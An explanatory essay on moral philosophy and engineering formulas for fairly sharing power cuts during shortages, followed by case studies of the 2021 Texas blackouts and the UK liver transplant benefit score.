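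The utility then learns that someone on North will also die without power. If a loss counts only when it is relevant to the gravest loss on either feeder, the 100 mild impairments no longer count, because they are not relevant to a death. The ten severe impairments on South outweigh the one death, so the utility should now cut North. Under this rule, learning that someone on North would die becomes the reason to cut power to North, including to that person.

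Comparing each loss only with those on the other feeder avoids this result, but then the same mild impairment can count on one feeder and not on the other. Tomlin fears that no version avoids both problems. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) reports that Scanlon later said he had been under no illusion that he had solved the problem of aggregation. Under a weighted sum, by contrast, an extra patient is always a further reason to keep a feeder on. The same is true under a constraint that forbids cutting off any known ventilator user, which is probably the safest way to put Scanlon's concern into software.

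The example also leaves out deaths among the million homes. On the invented figures for the town, an hour's outage causes 0.006 expected deaths among the 5,000 households on Flats, equivalent to 1.2 among a million similar households. A utility that kept one known patient's power on, however many other homes it had to cut off, might therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. Tomlin reports that Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to argue against adding up many people's small risks of death when the alternative is certain, serious harm to one person. But if a utility repeatedly cuts power to a million homes, some of the people exposed to those small risks will die.

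### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

Most people reject the third premise in everyday life, since they think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. Consider three things that an authority might do to help the larger number:

- A storm brings down the line to a village, and the utility sends its only repair crew to a bigger town first.
- In a shortage, the utility opens a switch and disconnects a paying customer.
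- A river is about to flood a city, and engineers divert the water onto a smaller town.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Philippa Foot's account, in which someone does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events or by keeping one going when it would have stopped. Someone allows harm by failing to stop such a sequence or by removing a barrier that was holding it back. On this account, the utility allows harm to the village, because the storm began the sequence, but the engineers do harm to the smaller town, because it would otherwise have stayed dry.

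Disconnecting the customer is the disputed case. Warren Quinn would count it as doing harm, because the utility's most direct contribution to the harm is an action. For Jeff McMahan, the answer would depend first on who provided the protection. In his example, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, then moves it to catch two other people. McMahan says the firefighter only allows the first person to die, while an enemy who took the net away would be doing harm. On his test, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person removing it also provided it, and it either needs their continuing effort or isn't yet working. A utility has to supply electricity continuously, so by this test it allows harm rather than doing it when it disconnects a customer.

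But the customer has paid for their supply. Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* changes the example so that a man moves the net to save his wife. He does harm if the net belongs to the person who is falling, but if it is his own, he merely declines to let that person use it. Whether a customer's supply is like their own net depends on their contract. A contract that promises uninterrupted power gives them a claim to it, while one that allows emergency cuts gives them a share of a supply that may fall short. A ventilator user whose contract allows cuts could fairly complain that nobody offered them any other kind.

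It also matters what would have happened otherwise. In a severe shortage, if the utility disconnected nobody, the whole grid could fail and Flats would lose power along with everywhere else. The utility still does more than allow Flats to lose power when it cuts the supply. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin, Sassan, shoots a man whom a second assassin would have shot anyway, and Sassan plainly kills him. But cutting off Flats is much easier to justify than flooding a dry town, because Flats could have lost power anyway. That justification fails if the utility cuts off Flats to relieve a line whose failure would have blacked out only Offices, because Flats would otherwise have kept its power and is then in the same position as the smaller town.

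Moving a danger onto fewer people may still be right. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, although Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander version, later decided that this was wrong. Kamm adds a version with five people on each track, where the bystander clearly shouldn't turn the trolley. A program that compares only totals would treat this as a tie and might turn it. If the other track held four people, the program would always turn it. A utility company could address this by requiring a substantial reduction in total harm before its program moves an outage onto a district that was otherwise safe.

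### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect holds that people may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares two bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. One aims to kill them to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other aims at a military target and knows that civilians will die. The deaths are a means only for the first pilot, since the second pilot's plan would work just as well if every civilian escaped.

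By this test, the harm in ordinary load shedding is a side effect. The utility wants demand to fall by 10 MW, and if every home on Flats had a charged battery, the plan would succeed without anyone suffering. If a utility instead blacked out a district to frighten a regulator into raising prices, the harm would be a means, because that plan works only if people suffer.

However, the utility does intend the disconnection, and darkness follows so closely that calling it a side effect may seem artificial. In Quinn's version of the doctrine, harming people is instead more serious when the agent deliberately involves them in something to achieve a purpose and this contributes to the harm. Load shedding is the more serious kind, because the utility balances the grid by disconnecting these customers. Diverting the river isn't, because the engineers' plan would work equally well if the land were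 empty. Quinn still allows the more serious kind if the benefit is larger, and preventing a regional blackout would probably be enough.

Even on the traditional version, an unintended harm is excusable only if the benefit is in proportion to it and the agent has looked for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argued that agents must also accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm they cause. For an electric utility, this could mean buying expensive emergency power, or lending batteries to people on ventilators before a shortage begins.

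### Whether automation changes this

Quinn's example of a train suggests that operators can do more than allow an outage, even though nobody acts at the moment a relay trips. You are on a train to rescue some drowning people when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to arrive. Quinn says you kill that person, because the train acts as your agent. A utility that leaves its relays armed because it wants the load gone is in much the same position.

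Operators may also have a stronger duty than an onlooker to stop a mistaken cut. In another example from the same encyclopedia entry, someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Intuitively, the poisoner must give the warning even if the alternative is to save five strangers from drowning. Failing to undo harm one has set in motion seems worse than an ordinary failure to help. An operator who sees the utility's program about to cut the wrong feeder is in a similar position, though unlike the poisoner, the operator had no malice.

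Whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to a machine depends on why doing harm is worse. Some explanations appeal to the agent's personal point of view, which a program without experiences doesn't have. Others appeal to the victim. Quinn argued that if people could injure you whenever they gained more than you lost, your body wouldn't really be yours. Kamm points out that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, warns that driverless cars differ from human agents in ways that affect how the distinction applies. But a resident of Flats loses the same things whether a person or a program opens the switch, so the explanations that appeal to the victim should apply to both.

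### What everyone could accept beforehand

Automation requires people to choose a rule before the emergency, and Taurek himself described how numbers could then matter. In his example, a volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a few in the south, and a Coast Guard captain has the only ship. The captain doesn't own the ship, so he can't decide where to send it by personal preference. If the islanders bought it together, not knowing where they would be during an eruption, they could all agree to save the larger number, because this gives each of them the best chance of being saved.

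The same reasoning works for the drug. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six patients survives with a probability of 5/6 if the five get it, but only 1/2 if a coin decides. More generally, when everyone is equally likely to be in every position:

each person's risk = total expected harm ÷ number of people

The town has 11,000 households. If they didn't know which feeder they were on, each would face about a 1 in 2.75 million risk of a death from a four-hour cut to Offices, and a 1 in 458,000 risk from a cut to Flats. The plan with the smallest total would therefore also be the best one for each person. They could all choose to cut Offices without believing that anyone's life matters less.

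The argument from prior acceptance supports more adding up than Scanlon would want. If the million residents and the ventilator patient didn't know which of them would be on the ventilator, each would face about a one-in-a-million risk of being that person. People accept small risks of death when they drive to see friends, so they might accept this one to avoid an hour of darkness. If so, the argument would support letting the patient die.

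But the patient already knows who they are, and nobody has asked them. Taurek raises this problem with his own island example. If a minority always lives in the south, a policy of saving the larger number gives them less for the same investment. They could reasonably insist on an equal share of the ship's benefits, a lower contribution or compensation elsewhere. Taurek thinks it would be less hypocritical to force them to go along than to tell them that morality requires it.

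A power grid is closer to this second island. Nobody knows when a power station will fail, but the utility and the residents of Flats both know who lives there. A program that minimises money lost will cut off Flats every time. Ten four-hour shortages would cause an expected 0.24 deaths on Flats and none on the other feeders. Residents of Hill can easily accept this rule because they never lose power under it, but residents of Flats would accept it only if they did not know where they lived.

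Parfit replied that unfair payments are no reason to flip a coin. Suppose David stood to lose only his umbrella, while the other five would lose their lives. It would be unfair to charge him for a rescue service that would never help him, but nobody would toss a coin between five lives and an umbrella. The five should pay David's share instead. A utility could likewise charge Flats less, which would reasonably compensate residents for spoiled food and cold evenings. But a lower bill can't compensate someone who dies, so residents who face that risk in every shortage have good reason to demand that other districts take a turn at losing power.

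## Fairness rules for sharing out a shortage

Residents of Flats who want other districts to take a turn are complaining about fairness, and a rule that only minimises the total can't take that complaint into account. The philosopher John Broome has tried to say exactly what fairness requires when there isn't enough to go round, and engineers have written several formulas meant to achieve it.

### Claims and lotteries

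Some reasons for giving a person something are duties we owe to that person. Broome calls these duties "claims", and holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A claim might come from a need, a right or a debt of gratitude.

Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that this makes fairness purely comparative. If a utility can supply only one of two households with equal claims, supplying neither would be perfectly fair. Broome can accept this because he thinks fairness is only one part of morality. We also have reason to satisfy claims, and the benefit of supplying one household usually outweighs the unfairness. Broome's *Kamm on fairness* (1998) applies the same reasoning to a choice between saving five people and saving one. He agrees with Taurek that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but he agrees with Parfit that we should save the five,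 since he thinks the greater good overrides fairness in this case.

Broome's main argument for his theory is that it explains the value of lotteries. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible thing. A lottery treats them equally by giving both the same chance, but unequally because only one gets the thing. The lottery is less fair than giving the thing to nobody, but fairer than handing it to one of them without a draw.

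A program that minimises expected harm doesn't take this difference into account. If cutting Hill and cutting Flats had the same expected harm, tossing a coin between them would too, so the program could cut Hill every time without scoring any worse. According to Piller, the economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967 to an attempt to derive utilitarianism from axioms about rational choice. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) also finds a utilitarian approach to random selection inadequate.

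When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a lottery that gives stronger claims better odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. He asks why someone who needs a medicine to save their little finger should have even one chance in a thousand of getting it when someone else needs it to save their life. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery in such a case, because neglecting a much stronger claim would be much more unfair. But if one person is only very slightly less needy than another, it does seem unfair to give that person no chance at all. This seems right, and it suggests treating feeders differently. A utility can keep Hospital on throughout, while the claims on Hill, Flats and Offices are close enough that none of them should always be the one that loses power.

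Cutting off everyone's power could still count as perfectly fair under Broome's formula, which is odd. To prevent this, Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, add the requirement that claims be satisfied as far as possible. In their example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60, but has only 40 left. He satisfies Broome's formula if he pays them 10 and 30, but also if he pays them 5 and 15 and keeps the rest. Wintein and Heilmann hold that their added requirement takes priority when it conflicts with proportionality. For a grid, that would mean supplying as much electricity as the network can deliver before evening out the shortage between users.

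### Taking turns

Electricity is easier to share than a single dose of medicine because a utility can supply different people at different times. If outages rotate, people with equal claims can get equal hours of power, which is better than an equal chance of getting everything or nothing.

If Hospital is protected and the other three feeders take equal turns, each is off for 80 minutes. This costs $360,000 and results in 0.012 expected deaths. Both figures are three times the lowest available, since cutting Flats alone would cost $120,000 and cutting Offices alone would result in 0.004 expected deaths.

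Equal hours can still expose people to unequal danger. Of the 0.012 expected deaths, 0.008 are on Flats, where an hour without power is expected to cause three times as many deaths as on Hill. Rotation also works badly when most of the damage happens at the start of an outage. If three workshops would each lose a $50,000 batch as soon as the power failed, taking turns would ruin three batches instead of one.

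### Five rules and their formulas

In the formulas below, hᵢ is the burden on user i, and n is the number of users. The burden could be measured in hours without power, megawatts cut or expected deaths, and the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of formula.

A rule of least total harm chooses the plan with the smallest

Σ hᵢ

The moral idea behind the rule is that a given harm counts the same whoever suffers it, but the rule fails when it puts the whole burden on the same people each time. Adding weights doesn't necessarily help, because weights express whose loss matters more, not how evenly people share the losses. In *Fairly Extreme*, Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) doubled the weight on two loads in a simulated network. The optimiser moved cuts from those loads to others, but inequality across all the loads hardly changed.

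To get the best outcome for the worst-off, a program instead minimises the largest burden:

maxᵢ hᵢ

Engineers often connect rules based only on the worst-off person's share with the political philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the position of the least advantaged. Such rules leave out everyone else's share. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) gives an example in which three households each need 2 kW but only 4 kW is available. The second household's line runs through the first, so the second can have power only when the first does. The best plan for the worst-off gives them power half the time, for example by supplying the first two households for half the day and the third for the other half. But the first household could stay on alongside the third without reducing anyone else's supply. A rule based only on the worst-off ranks these two plans equally. The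 leximin rule maximises the supply of the worst-off, then the next worst-off, and so on, so it keeps the first household on all day.

Even the simpler rule can be hard to compute when each household must receive either all the power it needs or none. Hartman and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether every household can have power at least half the time, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. For example, if supply is half of total demand, the program has to split the households into two groups with exactly equal demand. For networks that branch like a tree, Hartman and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that approximates the leximin solution to any chosen accuracy.

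Proportional fairness looks at what people receive. If xᵢ is the electricity supplied to user i, the program maximises

Σ log xᵢ

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's supplies, so a 10% gain counts the same for someone who has little as for someone who has plenty. Suppose a utility has 12 units of energy for two villages, and an hour of supply takes one unit for the near village and two for the far one. Maximising total hours gives the near village 12 hours and the far one none. Maximising the hours of the worst-off village gives each village 4. Proportional fairness is a compromise that gives the near village 6 hours and the far one 3. People who take more energy to supply get less, but everyone gets some. However, the rule takes no account of what the electricity is for, so a ventilator has no priority over a heated pool.

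Ali, Mansoor and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation Based Soft Load Shedding*, propose replacing blackouts with household quotas, which smart meters would enforce. They use a family of rules called α-fairness:

maximise Σ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

When α is 0, the program maximises the total supplied. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the program uses the logarithm instead, which gives proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the best outcome for the worst-off. These last two rules agree if everyone draws on one supply and is equally easy to serve. In the town, both therefore give equal turns if the utility counts hours of supply.

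Another approach is to keep minimising the total but limit inequality. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, do this with a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

Σᵢ Σⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)h̄) ≤ β

Here h̄ is the average burden. The coefficient on the left side adds up the differences in burden between all pairs of users. It is 0 when everyone bears the same burden and 1 when one user bears all of it. Engineers set the limit β. The rule is based on the moral idea that equality matters in itself, but the coefficient doesn't depend on who bears the larger burden. Cutting Hill for 72 minutes, Flats for 24 and Offices for 144 gives a coefficient of 0.5 and 0.0072 expected deaths. Swapping the times for Flats and Offices would leave the coefficient at 0.5 but raise expected deaths to 0.0172.

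Sundar and colleagues introduced a different limit, called ε-fairness:

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(Σ hᵢ²) ≤ Σ hᵢ

For a given total, the square root of Σ hᵢ² is largest when one user bears everything and smallest when everyone bears the same. Setting ε to 0 therefore allows any plan, and setting it to 1 allows only perfectly equal ones. The aim is to guarantee a minimum level of evenness and then do as little harm as possible. Sundar and colleagues apply the rule to megawatts cut, so a plan that takes 2 MW each from a large district and a small village counts as perfectly fair, even if 2 MW is all the village uses. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the share of each area's demand that the program cuts.

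With Hospital protected and danger rising steadily with time, the rules give these plans for the town. The last two apply their limits to hours off:

| Rule | Hill (min) | Flats (min) | Offices (min) | Money lost | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total deaths | 0 | 0 | 240 | $600,000 | 0.0040 |
| Fewest hours off for the worst-off feeder | 80 | 80 | 80 | $360,000 | 0.0120 |
| Fewest deaths on the worst-off feeder | 72 | 24 | 144 | $480,000 | 0.0072 |
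| Least total deaths with a Gini limit of 0.5 | 120 | 0 | 120 | $480,000 | 0.0060 |
| Least total deaths with ε of at least 0.5 | 88 | 0 | 152 | $512,000 | 0.0055 |

The worst-off rule appears twice because its result depends on what it measures. A utility that promised "fairness to the worst-off" without saying what it was measuring could cut Flats off for either 80 minutes or 24.

### When minimising a sum spreads the harm

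These figures hold only if the fourth hour without power is no more dangerous than the first. But later hours are more dangerous, because homes get colder and batteries run down. If expected deaths instead rise with the square of the hours off, with the same coefficients as before, an outage of t hours causes 0.002t² expected deaths on Hill, 0.006t² on Flats and 0.001t² on Offices.

Cutting Offices alone now results in 0.001 × 4² = 0.016 expected deaths. Equal turns result in the same number, 0.009 × (4/3)² = 0.016. The program achieves the lowest total, 0.0096, by cutting Hill for 72 minutes, Flats for 24 and Offices for 144.

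As with Zhou and Zhu's squared costs, each extra minute of outage on a feeder adds more to the total risk than the minute before. If the program starts with Offices off for the full four hours, it can therefore lower the total by moving minutes of outage to Hill and Flats until an extra minute would add the same risk on every feeder. At that point, the risk on each feeder rises by 0.0048 expected deaths per hour of outage.

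The program spread the outage only because this reduced the total harm. If harm came mostly at the start of an outage, as with the ruined batches, the same objective would concentrate the outage on one feeder. A power company therefore can't cite spread-out cuts as evidence that fairness is part of its program's objective.

Still, taking equal turns increases expected deaths by a smaller factor when long outages are disproportionately harmful. Equal turns led to three times the lowest number of expected deaths when danger rose steadily, but they lead to only 1.67 times the lowest number here. A utility that assumes danger rises steadily when it actually accelerates will overestimate how much rotating outages increases expected deaths.

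### The price of fairness

Engineers measure this sacrifice as the price of fairness:

(total under the fair rule − lowest possible total) / lowest possible total

The effect of fairness rules on total cuts and costs varies widely between studies of small networks. Fang and colleagues took a standard 14-node test network, doubled its demand and removed its largest generator, which left 440 MW of capacity for 518 MW of demand. With a loose Gini limit of 1, the cuts fell on three nodes, one of which lost almost all its power. Tightening the limit to 0.05 spread the cuts across the network. This required only 1.03 MW more load shedding and raised the total cost by 1.27%.

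Sundar and colleagues tested the same network but damaged five lines in each of 9,765 scenarios. In the worst scenario, an ε of 0.1 increased the total cut by 24%, 0.5 by 142% and 0.9 by 402%. Perfect equality was possible in only 634 scenarios. Minimising the largest cut sometimes raised the total cut to eleven times the minimum.

The difference probably comes from the kind of damage. When a generator fails but the lines still work, a megawatt saved in one place can usually help another. When a storm isolates a village from every power station, cutting other people's power doesn't help the village. A program can make the outage more equal only by disconnecting people who could have kept their supply, and the worst-off rule permits such cuts as long as none is larger than the village's. Wintein and Heilmann's requirement to satisfy claims as far as possible would forbid them. A utility could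 follow that requirement by requiring even cuts only among users whose cuts relieve the shortage.

These studies measure the loss from fairness in electricity or money, which can hide the added harm. Every plan for the town withholds the same 40 MWh, so equal turns lose no extra electricity. But they raise expected deaths 200% above the lowest achievable number, or 67% if danger rises with the square of the hours without power.

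Fairness limits can also give some areas priority. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* caps each area's cut relative to the average, limits the gap between any two areas and adds limits for five community characteristics: disability, language, minority status, transport and housing type. For each characteristic, the program multiplies the share of power cut in each area by the area's score, then limits the sum. The stated aim is to make the cuts independent of these characteristics. But because the shares and scores cannot be negative, a tight limit shifts cuts away from high-scoring areas, which protects those areas rather than treating all areas equally. That protection may well be justified, since a disabled resident often has a stronger claim to power.

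A program with fairness limits can still run fast enough to use in an emergency. In the same study, a neural network learned which constraints would determine the solution, so the program had to solve only a set of linear equations. On a 73-node network, this cut the solving time from about six seconds to 0.3 milliseconds. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) describes a simpler method that doesn't use machine learning. It rotates outages to cap the disparity between areas and reserves feeders that serve clinics and lifts. In a simulation on synthetic data, this method reduced the paper's measure of disparity from 5.61 to 0.69.

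Such results are difficult to compare. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on local networks, much of it about limits on solar power. They found no common definitions of fairness and few measurements of the losses it causes. They report that network operators usually bear these losses through higher costs, but that customers in well-placed locations sometimes bear them too. In load shedding, those customers lose power that they would have kept under the cheapest plan.

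### Who is compared, and over how long

The calculations for the town compare feeders, but the claims belong to people. An hour without power causes an expected 1.2 deaths per million households on Flats, 1 on Hill and about 0.33 on Offices. Flats looked three times as dangerous as Hill mainly because more people live there. If a utility equalised the risk per household instead of the deaths per feeder, Flats would be off for 41 minutes rather than 24, Hill for 50 and Offices for 149. Hill's residents would have good reason to prefer comparing households.

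Comparing households can still hide differences between the people in them, such as one person who needs a ventilator. But it shows, as feeder rules do not, that the 1,000 households on Hospital's line have an advantage: they never take a turn being cut off, although most of them probably have no stronger claim to power than anyone else. Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms to manage load shedding events in developing countries*, worked on sharing cuts between individual homes, because disconnecting large areas without regard to fairness leaves some homes with the worst of the cuts. Where a utility has equipment that can switch homes separately, the hospital's neighbours could take turns too.

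Fairness also depends on the period considered. Suppose the town held a fresh lottery in each of ten shortages to decide which of the three unprotected feeders to cut off. Every draw would be fair, but there would be a 23% chance that one of the feeders would lose power in six or more shortages. The philosopher Gerard Vong argues that Broome's lotteries are unfair in cases that extend over time, and that a fair lottery must then extend over time as well. Le Blevennec (2023) responds to Vong in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*. A utility can avoid much of the problem by recording outages and, in the next shortage, cutting off a feeder that has had fewer hours without power.

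But equal hours over a year don't guarantee a good plan for each evening. Over three four-hour shortages, the town could cut off one feeder for the whole of each shortage, or rotate the outage among all three feeders during every shortage. Both plans leave every feeder off for four hours in total. If danger rises with the square of the hours a feeder is off in each shortage, the first plan leads to 0.144 expected deaths and the second to 0.048. The town should therefore keep each outage short and use the record to correct any inequality in later shortages.

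A record of planned cuts would still leave out the time people spend waiting for repairs. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) extends fairness to this stage by dividing a damaged network among repair centres. Each centre exchanges information with its neighbours and adjusts its territory until the division meets a fairness condition. The record should also count the hours spent waiting for repairs, because an equal share of planned cuts would not make up for storm damage that keeps Flats dark for two days after everyone else has power again.

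## Two allocation systems in use: Texas power cuts and British liver transplants

A record of each district's hours without power is useful only if the utility can rotate the cuts. In Texas in February 2021, many utilities couldn't, and some neighbourhoods had no power for days while others never lost it. Those utilities were following simple priority rules. The United Kingdom's national liver transplant scheme works much more like an optimiser, since it offers each donated liver to the patient with the highest benefit score. Critics say this has put younger patients at a disadvantage.

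### How Texas ran short

Extreme cold and freezing rain reached Texas in the second week of February 2021. Wind turbines iced up, gas wells froze and power stations began to fail. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability standards body NERC, reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation for more than two days from the morning of 15 February. That is nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had ever recorded.

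Between 1 and 2 a.m. that day, ERCOT began ordering utilities to disconnect customers. Frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz, almost exactly the level at which the first under-frequency relays would trip. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and power stations could have started to disconnect after nine minutes. The operators' cuts raised the frequency in time, so people working from lists of circuits did nearly all the load shedding, with the relays as a backup. ERCOT's orders peaked at 20,000 MW. With the smaller cuts on neighbouring grids, FERC and NERC put the total at 23,418 MW, the largest controlled load shedding in US history.

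Some of the cuts made the power shortage worse. Gas-fired power stations need a steady supply of gas from wells, compressors and processing plants, many of which run on electricity. Most of these sites weren't on the utilities' lists of critical loads, so utilities cut them off like any other customer, and the power stations that depended on them lost fuel. Wellheads had begun to freeze the week before, so the cuts weren't the main cause of the gas shortage. But they show how a list of critical loads can fail when nobody has checked what the grid itself depends on.

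### Why the cuts didn't rotate

Skibell and Lee (2021) report in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* that ERCOT's order was so large that many utilities left some neighbourhoods off until the crisis was over. Suppose, for illustration, that critical circuits carry 40% of a utility's load. Circuits with under-frequency relays carry another 25%, and the utility wants to keep those on because a relay can't help in the next emergency if its circuit is already off. That leaves 35% to rotate. If ERCOT orders a 5% cut, each of the remaining circuits is off for one hour in seven. If it orders a 30% cut, each is off for six hours in seven, and at 35% they are all off the whole time.

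Households could therefore escape the cuts because their circuit happened to be on a relay that protected the grid, or because they lived near a hospital. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant whom Skibell and Lee interviewed, explained that one circuit often supplies both a hospital and hundreds of ordinary customers, so the utility can't keep the hospital on without keeping them on too. She called these customers "essentially freeloading", and said that circuits without critical loads tend to serve more low-income residents.

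In Austin, 43% of the city utility's customers had no power on the morning of 16 February. The figure was 8% in the postcode covering downtown, and between 62% and 77% in two neighbouring postcodes in East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents. Local politicians blamed East Austin's shortage of hospitals and other critical facilities on segregation, which the city had formalised in a 1928 plan that set aside a "Negro District" east of downtown.

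Hospitals don't fully explain which areas kept power, because some Austin postcodes with a hospital still had more than half their customers without it. Smaller circuits would let a utility protect the hospital without protecting so many of its neighbours. Smart meters could in principle switch off individual homes, but an energy researcher at the University of Texas told Skibell and Lee that the system running them could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day, when the crisis would have required millions.

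### How many people died

Early reports gave at least 100 deaths. FERC and NERC put the total at no fewer than 210, most of them connected to the power cuts. *Disaster Response and Equity* (2023), from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, gives 246. About two thirds of them were from exposure to extreme cold. Other people died when a chronic illness got worse, or from carbon monoxide after trying to keep warm. The count also includes deaths from road accidents and falls, which a fully powered grid might not have prevented.

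Official counts include only deaths that someone has linked to the storm. BuzzFeed News instead compared the number of people who died in Texas that week with the number expected, and estimated about 700 extra deaths, with a range from roughly 430 to 980. Such an estimate can include people whose heart disease or diabetes became fatal in a cold house, but it doesn't identify them. None of these figures measures deaths from load shedding alone. Ice also brought down local lines, and without load shedding the whole grid could have collapsed.

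### Who lost power

In *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, Shah and colleagues (2023) used satellite images of lights at night because few utilities would release neighbourhood data. They divided the images into squares about 450 metres across and compared each square's brightness during the storm with its brightness over the previous year. They counted a square as having lost power if it had dimmed by more than a set amount. They then matched the results to census areas that typically have fewer than 2,000 residents.

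In the areas with the highest share of minority residents, 33% of people lost power on average, against 18–19% in predominantly white areas. The simple averages barely varied with income, staying between 22% and 24% from the poorest fifth of areas to the richest. When the researchers allowed for race, location and other factors together, richer areas were more likely to lose power, mainly where many minority residents lived. A critical facility in the area lowered the odds of an outage by only about 16%, too little to explain the racial gap. That figure may understate the protection from being on the same circuit as a hospital, because circuits don't follow census boundaries and an area with a hospital can get most of its power from other circuits.

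The satellite passes only once a night, and clouds hid more than 60% of the state on three of the four storm nights. When Shah and colleagues checked their map of Houston against voltage sensors, nearly nine in ten of the outages they had detected were real, but they had missed about a quarter of the squares where the sensors recorded an outage. They also couldn't distinguish deliberate cuts from outages caused by fallen lines. An earlier satellite analysis, cited by the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, put the gap at 47% against 10–11%, so the estimate depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

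Surveys found a smaller gap in who lost power at all. In a University of Houston survey, 72% of Black and Latino respondents had an outage, compared with 66% of white respondents. Differences in duration were larger. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness reports research from Columbia and Stanford in which the odds of losing power for at least 24 hours in a row were 1.7 times as high for Black households as for white ones. Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) surveyed 753 people by telephone and found longer outages among Black residents, renters and people with children. These findings are consistent with the satellite data, because a satellite that passes once a night is much more likely to detect a three-day outage than a two-hour one, so a gap in duration would look like a gap in who lost power.

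The evidence on income is conflicting. Nejat, Solitare and colleagues (2022), in *Equitable Community Resilience*, looked at the last stage of the recovery, when about 400,000 customers were still waiting for power, and found that richer and whiter counties had recovered faster. They also compared satellite images of Houston from before and during the storm. Neighbourhoods that went dark had slightly lower incomes, more poverty and many more blocks of flats, but the share of Black residents made no significant difference. They chose the amount of dimming that counted as an outage partly because it produced the most statistically significant results, which makes chance findings more likely.

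Shah and colleagues saw no clear racial pattern within Houston's county either. Part of the statewide gap seems to come from where people live, since the worst-hit counties in the south and east have more minority residents. But minority areas still had higher odds of an outage when the researchers allowed for county. Across Austin, Skibell and Lee found no significant link between income and outages, and some wealthy suburbs lost power almost completely. The evidence that the outages affected minority residents more across Texas is fairly strong. It is plausible that poor neighbourhoods were also worse affected in some cities and among the places where power returned last, but this is not established for the state.

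### How the British liver score works

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK liver transplant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. About 70% of those who join the non-emergency list get a liver within two years. The National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in March 2018, covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose who gets the liver.

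Patients who will die very soon without a transplant go first in the national scheme, along with a few other small groups. A weighted lottery then sends 90% of the remaining livers to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and 10% to people with rarer conditions, who are ranked mainly by waiting time. For each liver that goes to the larger group, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every patient who could receive it. The score combines 21 facts about the patient, such as age and blood results, with seven about the donor.

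The charity British Liver Trust explains that the designers considered three aims. Offering livers by need puts the sickest patients first. Offering them by "utility" (here meaning how long the patient would live with the new liver) puts first the patients who would do best afterwards. The scheme combines the two by ranking patients on the difference a transplant would make:

benefit = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

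Each prediction comes from a Cox model, a standard statistical method for estimating how long people survive. It starts with the survival curve of a reference patient, S₀(t), the chance that this patient is still alive after t days. It then adjusts the curve for an actual patient:

S(t) = S₀(t)^r, where r = exp(Σ βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ))

Here xⱼ is one fact about the patient, μⱼ is its reference value, and βⱼ is a weight that statisticians estimated from past cases. The result r is the patient's risk relative to the reference patient's. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of living a year and the actual patient's risk is twice as high, the actual patient has a 0.8², or 64%, chance. Patients with cancer have two such models, one for survival with a transplant and one for survival without, and patients without cancer have another two (*Responsiveness Verification*, 2025).

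Adding up the daily chances of being alive gives the expected number of days of life. The scheme stops adding at five years (1,826 days), so the score is roughly the number of extra days a patient can expect to live in that time. Doctors can decline a liver on their patient's behalf, and it then goes to the next person, but they can't move a patient up the list.

### Younger patients and the five-year limit

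A transplant can give a young person several more decades, so one might expect a benefit score to favour the young. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why it tends to do the opposite. The following figures are invented, but show the mechanism:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
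| Days alive in the next five years with a transplant | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Days alive in the next five years without one | 900 | 300 |
| Score | 700 | 1,300 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 31 | 12 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. Most people who receive a transplant survive the first five years, so the part of the score that measures life with a new liver is nearly the same for everyone. Patients' scores differ almost entirely because of how soon each would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need, and that age raises the predicted need.

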